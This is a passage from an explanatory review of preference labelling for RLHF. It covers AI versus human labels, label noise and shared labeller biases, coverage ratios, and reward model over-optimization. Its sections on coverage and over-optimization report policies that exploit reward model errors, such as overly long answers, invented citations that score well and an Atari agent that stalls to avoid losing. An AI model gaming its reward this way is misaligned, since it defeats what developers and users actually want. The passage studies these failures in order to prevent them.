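The last row shows why the saving is less certain than it looks. Instead of collecting new labels, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries). The targeted "human" labels came from this cleaned set. A team starting from scratch would not have a full set of human labels to use for cleaning. Cleaning also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn, which probably helped it reach the high accuracy. The 6 to 7% figure is therefore good evidence that targeting beats random checking, but weaker evidence about how many new human labels a real project would need.

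The method can also miss errors that the AI judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do so too. The gap will then be large and positive, so the program will treat the label as reliable. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the apparently safe pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. This check should catch a major disagreement but could easily miss a narrow one.

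Mixing human and AI labels doesn't automatically help. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both and found no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Perspective* describes a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and can provably recover human preferences under certain assumptions. NVIDIA used both human comparisons from Scale AI and AI feedback for several of its Nemotron models, according to Lambert.

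### Consistent but biased judges

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the opposite. Tired people may make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large dataset, but an AI judge biased towards its own style will favour that style every time. Researchers have found that models tend to prefer their own responses to other models' responses.

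In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) studied which features of a text AI judges respond to. In one dataset, people and GPT-3 had chosen the more positive or more negative of two sentences. GPT-3's choices followed strongly emotional words more closely than people's did. Given a sentence about "terrific" green tea and one saying the food was exactly what the menu had promised, GPT-3 rated the tea sentence as more positive, while people chose the one about the food. Many readers might agree with GPT-3 on that pair, but a reward model trained on such choices will learn to rely on emotional words.

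The team then trained separate reward models on human and AI choices and tested each on both. The second dataset compares answers to questions.

| Dataset and training labels | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, human | 49% | 33% |
| Sentiment, AI | 34% | 66% |
| Questions, human | 80% | 67% |
| Questions, AI | 69% | 75% |

When tested on human labels, the models trained on AI choices were 15 points less accurate for sentiment and 11 points less for questions. When tested on AI labels, the models trained on human choices were 33 points less accurate for sentiment and 8 points less for questions. Das and colleagues suggest that AI preferences are easier to learn, but their results support this only for sentiment.

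The judges and reward models in this study are old, and the question dataset has only 50 questions, so the size of the gap may not apply to current systems. The gap on human labels was smaller at Google, between 2 and 8 points, and the policies there were just as good. A mismatch between reward models is therefore a reason to test the policy with people, but it doesn't prove that the policy is worse.

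AI labels can also hide disagreement. When Das and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label subjective texts several times, its answers varied less than different people's answers did and leaned towards the majority view. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive, a set of human labels will usually include some that call it offensive, but an AI judge that always gives the majority answer will never label it that way.

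### When copying answers works better

A strong model can write good answers as well as judge them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compares how much each use teaches a smaller model. It starts with a common recipe, in which the smaller model is trained first to copy answers from GPT-3.5 and then on GPT-4's comparisons of answers. For most of the models tested, training on the comparisons raised the win rate in an automatic test by more than 10 points.

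But models that copied GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing, even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured models trained on its preferences. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a weaker model to write the answers than to judge them.

The researchers illustrated a possible reason with 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's actions were around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student got close to the teacher after copying 500,000 of the teacher's examples. When it learned instead from 500,000 perfectly judged pairs of its own actions, it improved but stayed well below the teacher, because the pairs contained hardly any excellent actions.

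This result doesn't mean that developers should replace human comparisons with human-written answers. Sharma and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to recognise a detailed, accurate answer than to write one. For a model, though, judging can take more compute than writing, because it has to read two complete responses first. Comparisons may also still help a laboratory that is training its strongest model, since it has no better model to imitate.

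### Do human preferences still give laboratories an advantage?

In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that human labels are losing their value. As models improve, companies need more expensive annotators to find any fault with the models' answers. Once a model knows more than its annotators, they may no longer be able to tell which of two responses is better, so their labels would be unreliable however much companies paid.

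Lambert doesn't think AI feedback will fully replace people. Academic studies often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as a major technical advantage. Human data might give them finer control over a product's behavior or a model's personality, but Lambert says nobody has studied whether it does.

The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Many academic tests cover only ordinary chat, and some use an AI evaluator, which may favor the same answers as the AI judge. Google's study avoided the second problem by using human evaluators, but it covered only three tasks and a small policy. The laboratories' willingness to pay for human labels is more relevant to the strongest models, but they don't publish how much the labels improve those models. They could be paying for a real improvement or as a precaution against biases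 they haven't found.

Lambert recommends that a new team try AI feedback first, and expects the team will probably add human feedback as it grows. That order makes sense at 2026 prices because the team can find out cheaply what the AI judge gets right before paying people to correct the rest.

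## When do better labels matter more than more labels?

A team that pays people to compare responses can spend its next dollar on more comparisons or on more careful ones. The better choice depends on what is wrong with the labels it already has. Suppose a labeller compares two summaries of a Reddit post and picks the one that the developers think is worse. There are several possible reasons:

- Random error: the labeller was tired and clicked on the wrong summary. Most other labellers would have chosen the better one.
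- Disagreement: the labeller likes short summaries and the developers like thorough ones. Neither has made a mistake.
- Systematic error: everyone on the project assumes that a longer summary is more complete, and this labeller does too.

More labels can make up for random error, and we can calculate how many more are needed. When labellers disagree, more labels measure the disagreement more precisely but don't resolve it. More labels also don't correct an error that all the labellers share.

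### What random errors cost

Suppose that a share p of careful readers would pick summary A, and that a random mistake reverses each label with probability e. A wins a comparison if the labeller prefers A and makes no mistake, or prefers B and makes one:

observed share for A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

Labeling mistakes pull the observed share of labels favoring A towards 50%. If 60% of careful readers prefer A to B and mistakes reverse a quarter of the labels, only 55% of the labels favor A.

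With n labels, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 1/√n. It takes about 100 labels to tell 60% from an even split, because the margin has to be 10 percentage points. To tell 55% from an even split, the margin has to be 5 points, which takes 400 labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2e)²:

| Share of labels reversed | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
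|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The formula is most accurate for close pairs. When 90% of careful readers prefer summary A, measuring that share equally precisely takes about nine times as many labels at a 25% error rate as it would without errors, while the formula gives four times. But it takes few labels to find out which summary most careful readers prefer when the preference is this strong.

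We can use the formula to decide how much to pay for accuracy. A label with a 10% error rate is worth about 2.6 labels with a 25% error rate. If the less accurate labels cost $1 each, it makes sense to pay $2 for the more accurate ones, but not $3.

By this formula, Stiennon and colleagues also seem to have been right to label new pairs instead of collecting three labels for each pair. If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, the rise in agreement from 72% to 77% makes each majority label worth about 1.5 single labels, but producing one takes three.

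### When careful people disagree

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40%. The researchers point out that one summary may be accurate but leave out something important, while another covers everything but gets a detail wrong. Honest labellers can weigh these faults differently.

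If 60% of careful readers prefer summary A to summary B, ten thousand labels will give an estimate very close to 60%. A reward model trained on them will score A about 0.4 higher than B, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards summaries like A for everybody, including the 40% who prefer B. The developers still have to decide whose preference to follow, or whether to train the model to adapt to each reader.

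People can resolve some disagreements by discussing them. Researchers on the project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, or just persuaded each other. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

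### Errors that all labellers share

Suppose summary A's true score is 0.5 higher than summary B's. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, careful readers will choose A 62% of the time. But B is longer, and every labeller unconsciously adds 1 to its score for length. The gap they perceive is −0.5, so they choose A only 38% of the time.

A single label for this pair will be wrong 62% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 labellers will be wrong more than 99% of the time, so adding labels makes us more confident in the wrong answer. High agreement between labellers doesn't show that they are right, because people with the same bias tend to agree. An AI judge with a consistent bias has the same problem.

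Ziegler and colleagues seem to have run into an error of this kind. Their main summarisation model mostly copied whole sentences, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. A much simpler method, which copied only the first three sentences, beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and also beat the trained model.

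Copying does help keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each of two models. The copying model stuck to the facts in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The other model, which paraphrased more, stuck to the facts in only 11 and 20, often because it swapped names or combined sentences wrongly in the rest. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, so the labellers may have rewarded copying because it kept the facts straight.

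But this does not explain why the labellers liked copied sentences so much better than summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers took a shortcut and mainly checked for copying, which is quicker than checking a paraphrase.

If that is what happened, more labels from the same people would have taught the reward model the same shortcut more precisely. The final evaluation couldn't expose the problem either, because labellers from the same company judged the results, a kind of evaluation the researchers called "perilous". The researchers could see the problem by measuring how much of each summary came word for word from the source.

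### Training the labellers

In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues tried to close the gap between what the researchers wanted and what labellers rewarded. Besides switching to batches, they worked much more closely with the labellers:

- The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers, and only then wrote the instructions for everyone else.
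- New labellers did paid training. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
- Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean. This brought out unclear wording that they might have missed after reading the post.
- Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers and talk through disagreements in a chat room or on a video call.
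- Labellers earned an hourly wage however many pairs they judged, so they had less reason to take shortcuts.

On summaries from one of the models, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the labellers did about as well as the researchers themselves. The 2019 project's labellers fell well short of this, though the raw percentages aren't comparable because those labellers chose among four texts instead of two.

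In 2019, labellers almost always preferred a copy of a Reddit post's first three sentences to the human-written summary. In the new project, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, though the comparison is imperfect because the new project used a filtered set of posts. For news articles, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these judgements by hand. The 2019 labellers may therefore have been largely right about news and mostly wrong about Reddit.

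We also can't tell how much the better labels improved the final summaries, because the largest policy had 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in 2019, and the team changed the training method too. The labels took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a lot of the researchers' own.

Even with these labels, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The team had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

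### When both answers are good

Labelling can also get harder because the policy has improved. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that the share of pairs annotators rated as almost equal rose sharply as Llama 2's answers got better. The table shows how often each of Meta's two reward models agreed with the annotators on its own test set.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
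|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The safety model's accuracy was 94.3% on clearly different pairs and 55.3% on the closest ones. Its average accuracy therefore falls when the test contains more close pairs, even if the model hasn't changed. If half the pairs were clearly different and half were from the closest group, the model would score about 75%. If a fifth were clearly different and the rest were from the closest group, it would score 63%.

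More careful labelling may not help much with close pairs. If careful readers split 52 to 48, it takes about 2,500 perfect labels to distinguish that from an even split. The reward model's mistakes on such pairs also matter less, because the two answers are about equally good. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for the final policy.

The team did get more out of its labels by using the ratings. It changed the loss so that the reward model had to leave a larger gap between the scores of two answers when the annotator had called one significantly better. Average accuracy on the helpfulness test rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the same comparisons.

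It helped more to also ask annotators whether the responses in the safety comparisons were safe. Adding their answers to the training raised the share of unsafe responses that the reward model caught from 73% to 90%. Its accuracy on pairs rose by less than one point, so a team that looked only at that accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

### When to throw labels away

A team may do better by discarding labels that are much worse than the rest. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies this for chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and can click on the one they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully.

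The experiments used simulated users, usually 400 with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and each user guessed at random on some share of the pairs. A user who guesses on half the pairs gets about a quarter of all pairs wrong, so e is 0.25.

The program finds the careless users by showing everyone one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. In one test, the strong model's answer was better 98% of the time. A careful user should pick it 98% of the time, and someone who always guesses should pick it 50% of the time. A user who picks it 74% of the time is probably guessing on half the pairs.

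The researchers dropped the fifth of users who seemed least careful and trained a model with DPO on the remaining labels. They tested this on prompts from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, and with two mixes of users. In all four tests, the model's win rate against the starting model was between 1 and 6 points higher than that of a model trained on all the labels. The filtered set was smaller, so its advantage can't have come from size.

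Stiennon and colleagues found the opposite. Leaving out the labellers who agreed with them least didn't help, and removing labels that people gave with low confidence made the reward model less accurate.

The noise formula suggests why the results differ. When we pool labels of mixed quality, the dataset's value is roughly the number of labels times the square of the average of 1 − 2e. In the table, a value of 1 means every label is perfect and none is missing. The first row uses one of the user mixes that Cai and Li tested. The second is an invented example in which a fifth of the labels agree with the researchers 65% of the time and the rest 75%. The average is 73%, which matches Stiennon and colleagues' estimate for their training data.

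| | 1 − 2e, worst fifth | 1 − 2e, the rest | Value with all labels | Value without the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Trained labellers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Dropping the worst fifth has about the same effect as adding 13% more labels in the first case and losing 5% in the second. As a rule of thumb, a small group of labels is worth dropping only if its value of 1 − 2e is less than about half that of the rest. Labellers who have passed a training course will rarely make that many errors.

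The filter can't separate carelessness from unusual taste. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will look like someone who guesses. Users who share a bias towards the stronger model's style will look careful, so the filter doesn't correct that bias. The filter also depends on a difference between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering brought no improvement, although removing the users who were actually careless would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

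### Quantity and quality in the same experiment

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that RLHF benefits less from extra data and computing than pretraining does. The weak returns came from giving the policy more prompts to practise on. These prompts don't need human comparisons, so the result isn't evidence against buying more labels. The team collected more than 200,000 prompts. Results in mathematics and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

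*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts. The experiment didn't hold the amount of data constant, and it doesn't measure the value of extra comparisons.

The reward model improved when Hou and colleagues gave it more training data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Some datasets were the same size. For example, 5 solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both give 55,000 examples. At equal size, the reward model did better with more questions and fewer solutions to each.

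This result favours scale, but the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which leaves little room for disagreement. The team saw a possible problem on a test of general chat, where quality is more a matter of taste. A larger reward model led to a worse policy than a smaller one, perhaps because the larger model had learned the noise in people's preferences.

Liu and colleagues came closest to varying the quality of human labels while holding their number fixed. The same annotators labeled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks, using a different procedure for each set. The team measured how much each set improved a reward model that started with an average score of 71.0.

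| What the annotators could use | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The above, plus AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 |

Beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much too large for that. Giving people the means to check an answer helped far more than having them read it. The sets may not have stayed exactly the same size, because the annotators' judgements also decided which pairs to keep.

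The team's larger experiments didn't hold the number of pairs constant. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needed only about 290,000 of the 16 million pairs in an early version of the dataset to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But the score rose most at the stage that added the most checked pairs.

The checks had also led the team to set aside 14 million pairs. Many of these seemed to have their labels the wrong way round, so the team reversed the labels and added those pairs to the 26 million it had kept. The average score across seven tests rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In the noise formula, labels that are always wrong are as useful as labels that are always right, as long as we know which ones to reverse. Better checking therefore gave the team more usable labels as well as more accurate ones.

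## Why does it matter which responses the comparisons cover?

A team can have accurate labels and still train a bad policy, because the labels only cover the responses people judged. As training changes the policy, it may eventually produce mostly responses that were rare in the labelled data.

Coverage measures how much the trained policy differs from the source of the labelled data in the responses it is likely to write. For each response, Song and colleagues divide the trained policy's probability of writing it by its probability in the source of the labelled data. Their coverage ratio is the largest of these values.

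A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a team can't estimate the coverage ratio separately for each response. It would instead group responses by behaviour. A group's ratio is never higher than the largest ratio among its responses, so grouping can make coverage look better than it is, but not worse.

Suppose a team has 20,000 labelled responses, and 20 of them (0.1%) cite a study that doesn't exist. The reward model overrates these responses because they look well supported. After training, half of the policy's responses cite invented studies, so the ratio for this behaviour is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500.

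This problem would barely show up in the usual accuracy test. The 20,000 responses make 10,000 pairs, of which about 20 contain an invented study. Even if the reward model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy on similar pairs falls by only 0.2 percentage points. But if the trained policy writes both answers in each pair, three quarters of the pairs contain at least one invented study.

The table shows what different purchases would do.

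| Labelled responses | Cases with an invented study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from the old policy | 20 | 500 |
| 40,000 from the old policy | 40 | 500 |
| 20,000 from the old policy, 1,000 from the new one | 520 | 20 |
| 20,000 from each | 10,020 | 2 |

Doubling the labels from the old source adds 20 cases and doesn't change the ratio. Spending the same money on labels for the new policy's answers adds about 10,000 cases, and buying just 1,000 of these labels adds 500.

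### How the policy finds the reward model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. As the policy moves away from the labelled responses, it produces more responses of kinds the reward model saw little of in training. The scores can then keep rising while the real quality falls, which is known as over-optimization.

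Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. The large model could also score anything the policies wrote later, so the researchers could follow the "true" score throughout. For reinforcement learning, it fitted this formula:

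true score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the policy's distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) over the policy's own responses. The constant a sets how quickly the score improves early on, and b sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score is 1.4 at a distance of 2, peaks at about 1.8 near a distance of 4.5, and falls to 0.8 at a distance of 10.

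Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy will then write far longer answers than anyone wants. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point didn't solve the problem in their tests. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

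The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels could help. Suppose the team stops at a distance of 5, labels the new policy's answers, trains a new reward model and continues for another 5. If each half behaves like a new start, each adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.6 instead of the 0.8 expected without new labels. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, but they didn't test it. Fresh labels wouldn't help with errors that reduce a, such as random noise in the scores.

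Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula described how win rates changed with distance for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Labels gathered during training

The clearest early example of poor coverage comes from the Atari experiments. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies, repeating the same moves. The labels in this test came from a program that made no mistakes, so labelling errors can't be the reason. The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training, and the reward model had captured only part of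 the real goal. An untrained agent probably loses many points and wins few, which would explain why the reward model missed the value of scoring.

Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison using human labels and language models. The table shows how often people preferred the output of the policy trained with online labels to that of an offline policy, whose labels all covered text from the starting model. Both policies had the same number of labels.

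| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table has 64%.)

The researchers suggest that online labels may not have mattered for style tasks because those tasks need so little data. Coverage could also explain this. If the starting model already writes a cheerful continuation one time in ten, a policy that always writes one has a ratio of only 10 for that behaviour.

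Summaries changed more, as one easily measured behavior shows. The starting model began 1.3% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, while the policy trained with online labels did so 28.3% of the time, about 22 times as often. For news, the share rose from 10.4% to 77.6%, or about 7 times as often.

This is the most direct evidence here for buying fresh human labels, but part of the gap could come from noise between training runs. The judges also seem to have rewarded copying, so the online policy may have matched their preferences better without writing better summaries.

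### Fresh text without fresh labels

In many later experiments, "online" means that the policy writes new responses during training and a reward model trained on the old labels scores them. This is cheaper than paying people to label the new responses, but it may not sound useful, because everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences still comes from the old labels.

Song and colleagues show why it can help anyway. Suppose the starting model writes only answers A and B, and the labels imply that a good policy should write A 80% of the time and B 20%. DPO's loss depends only on how the odds of A against B change. A policy that writes A 8% of the time, B 2% and a third answer, C, 90% has the same odds, so it gets the same loss. DPO trains only on labelled answers, and C isn't one of them, so training doesn't correct the policy.

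DPO can provably fail even when the scores it implies for A and B are nearly right. With β at 0.05, an error of 0.01 in both scores lets C make up 18% of the output. Reinforcement learning would catch this because the policy would write C during training and get a huge penalty for an answer the starting model never gives.

DPO's guarantee therefore requires the data to cover every policy it might produce. Reinforcement learning with the penalty needs coverage only for policies fairly close to the starting model. In both cases, Song and colleagues bound how far the result can fall short of the best policy:

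shortfall ≤ constant × coverage ratio × √(average squared error of the reward model)

Reducing the ratio from 500 to 20 makes this limit 25 times smaller. To get the same reduction without changing the ratio, a team would have to cut the reward model's average squared error on the old data by a factor of 625. The formula gives a worst case, so actual gains could be much smaller.

The team also tested a compromise called HyPO, which runs DPO on the old labels and computes the penalty on fresh, unlabelled text from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The KL divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, but it needed no extra labels.

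But coverage doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss function, a relative of DPO's. The offline policies learned from existing pairs. The online policies generated their own pairs, and a model trained on those same existing pairs picked the winners. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, according to a larger model that stood in for human judges.

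The researchers then saved every pair of responses the online policy had written, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy saw the same responses with the same labels in a different order. If coverage were the whole explanation, the new policy should have done about as well as the online one. It did only on Chat Arena, a dataset of public votes on chatbot answers. On the other three datasets, the shuffled data brought little improvement over ordinary offline training.

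Timing therefore seems to matter too. A policy may learn most from pairs of answers it could plausibly have generated itself. This idea fits the finding that light shuffling did no harm. It also fits a test in which the team trained the starting model only on pairs generated by the finished online policy. Those answers were much better, but the new policy's win rate stayed low. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

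Shuffled data, however, worked about as well as online training when policies only learned to imitate the winning answer. It also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks when policies had up to 11 billion parameters. So coverage may explain more of the difference for larger models, although even the largest tested is small by 2026 standards.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

If a reward model works only on responses similar to its training data, a high score on a general test may be a poor predictor of how well it will train a particular policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on RewardBench, a widely used test, correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

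In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied this with a harder test, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

Reward models that suited the policy brought it to about the DPO level, whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the new test. Results were much worse when the reward model was built on a different version of the underlying language model or when its training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Some of the reward models with the highest test scores hardly improved the policy.

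Poor coverage is a natural explanation for the trouble with prompts, but a less obvious one for the effect of the choice of language model, which was larger. The coverage ratio depends on the labelled data and the policy, so it stays the same when a different network learns from the same labels. The two networks may generalize differently from the labelled examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

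Test scores tracked results much more closely when the reward model only had to choose the best of 16 answers from an unchanged policy, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Picking the best of 16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, a fixed limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. The chosen answers therefore stay close to what the policy already wrote.

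Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the model with the highest score. This is a reason for teams that pay for human labels to be careful with public datasets, even when the labels are accurate.

### Topics, languages and users

The ratio used so far is enough only if the labelled prompts resemble those the policy will receive later. If they don't, a team needs a similar ratio for prompts. For example, if 10% of an assistant's users write in Portuguese but only 0.1% of the labelled prompts are in Portuguese, the ratio for Portuguese is 100.

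The ratios for prompts and responses multiply. If invented studies are as common in Portuguese answers as in the earlier example, the ratio for an invented study in a Portuguese answer is 100 × 500, or 50,000. The team should expect 0.02 such cases among its 20,000 labelled responses, so it probably has none. Labelling the new policy's answers to the old prompts would barely help because those prompts are mostly in English, so the team needs more prompts in Portuguese.

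Some evidence suggests that covering a variety of topics helps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of comparisons. One was better for safety and for recognising answers that stay on topic, and the other was better for factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone for every language model they tried. The combined set was also larger, so some of this gain may come from quantity.

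A model may still do well on kinds of prompts missing from the comparisons, because models can generalize, as InstructGPT sometimes did from English to other languages. Instruction-following may carry over to Portuguese better than politeness, which differs more between languages. A team can check this with a few hundred Portuguese comparisons before paying for thousands.

Different kinds of users are harder to cover, because the same two answers to a prompt can deserve different labels depending on who is asking. A nurse who asks about a drug may want the dose straight away, while a patient may need the warnings first. If only nurses did the labelling, the data could contain both answers many times without showing what patients prefer. New samples from the policy won't fix this, so the team has to recruit patients, or at least tell labellers who is asking.

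### When more labels do widen coverage

More labels from the same source can still help. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, but above that, every size of model improved. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no benefit, while training once on four times as many helped substantially, so the extra labels must have taught the reward models something new.

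A larger sample is also more likely to include rare behaviour. If the source produces something once in 100,000 responses, a set of 20,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one example, and a set of 200,000 has an 86% chance. But finding cases this way takes a lot of labelling. To collect 500 invented studies, the team would have to label about 500,000 responses from the old policy, compared with 1,000 from the new one.

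Aouad and colleagues worked out how quickly the benefit grows in a simplified model, where nothing is known about a response that no comparison includes. A policy can then do no better than pick the best of the responses people have judged. The researchers proved this limit:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and s measures how much responses vary in quality. K is the KL divergence that the team allows, which is the square of the distance d used earlier. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. If a team has few labels, letting the policy move further doesn't raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

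If p is 1% and the team has 20,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.0. Doubling the number of comparisons doubles the cost but raises the logarithm only to 6.7. The policy can then usefully move a little further from the starting model, and the limit on the gain rises by about 6%.

The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without using information about which responses are good, so it doesn't apply to labels gathered on a policy that is already improving. The researchers leave that case to future work. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that, without deliberate exploration, sampling from the current policy can also fail for a very long time if the starting model almost never writes the best response.

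## Does active selection still beat random choice?

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how much the need for human labels limits preference learning. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that RLHF is "bottlenecked by the high cost of acquiring preference data". *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* describes collecting good preferences as a source of "costly bottlenecks". In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give the example of medical assistance, where each label may need an expert. All three papers propose using fewer labels by choosing them well.

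Results on active selection conflict. In March 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gained little over random selection. Even if selection adds little, labels can still be expensive.

### Twenty times the computing time

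Oh and colleagues studied online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picks some pairs, an AI judge labels them, and the policy trains on the result. One version picked pairs at random. The other used a two-stage rule adapted from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues:

1. Rank the prompts by entropy, estimated as the average negative log-probability of the policy's own responses. A high value means that the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. Keep the prompts at the top.
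2. Among the pairs for those prompts, keep the ones with the largest reward margin, which is the difference between the scores that DPO implies for the two responses.

The second stage selects pairs with large margins, whereas older rules look for pairs close to 50:50. A large margin means the policy already strongly favours one response, so the label is surprising only if the policy is wrong. DPO's update on a pair is proportional to the probability that the policy gave to the losing response. With a margin of 3, that probability is about 0.05 if the policy was right and 0.95 if it was wrong, while a margin of zero always gives 0.5. If the policy is right on 60% of the pairs with a margin of 3, the average probability is 0.41. Once it is right on 95% of them, the average falls to about 0.1.

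Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) also tested Muldrew's method in *ActiveDPO* and gave a similar explanation for its results. The method worked well on a Gemma model, but on Llama 2 it fell behind random selection after a good start.

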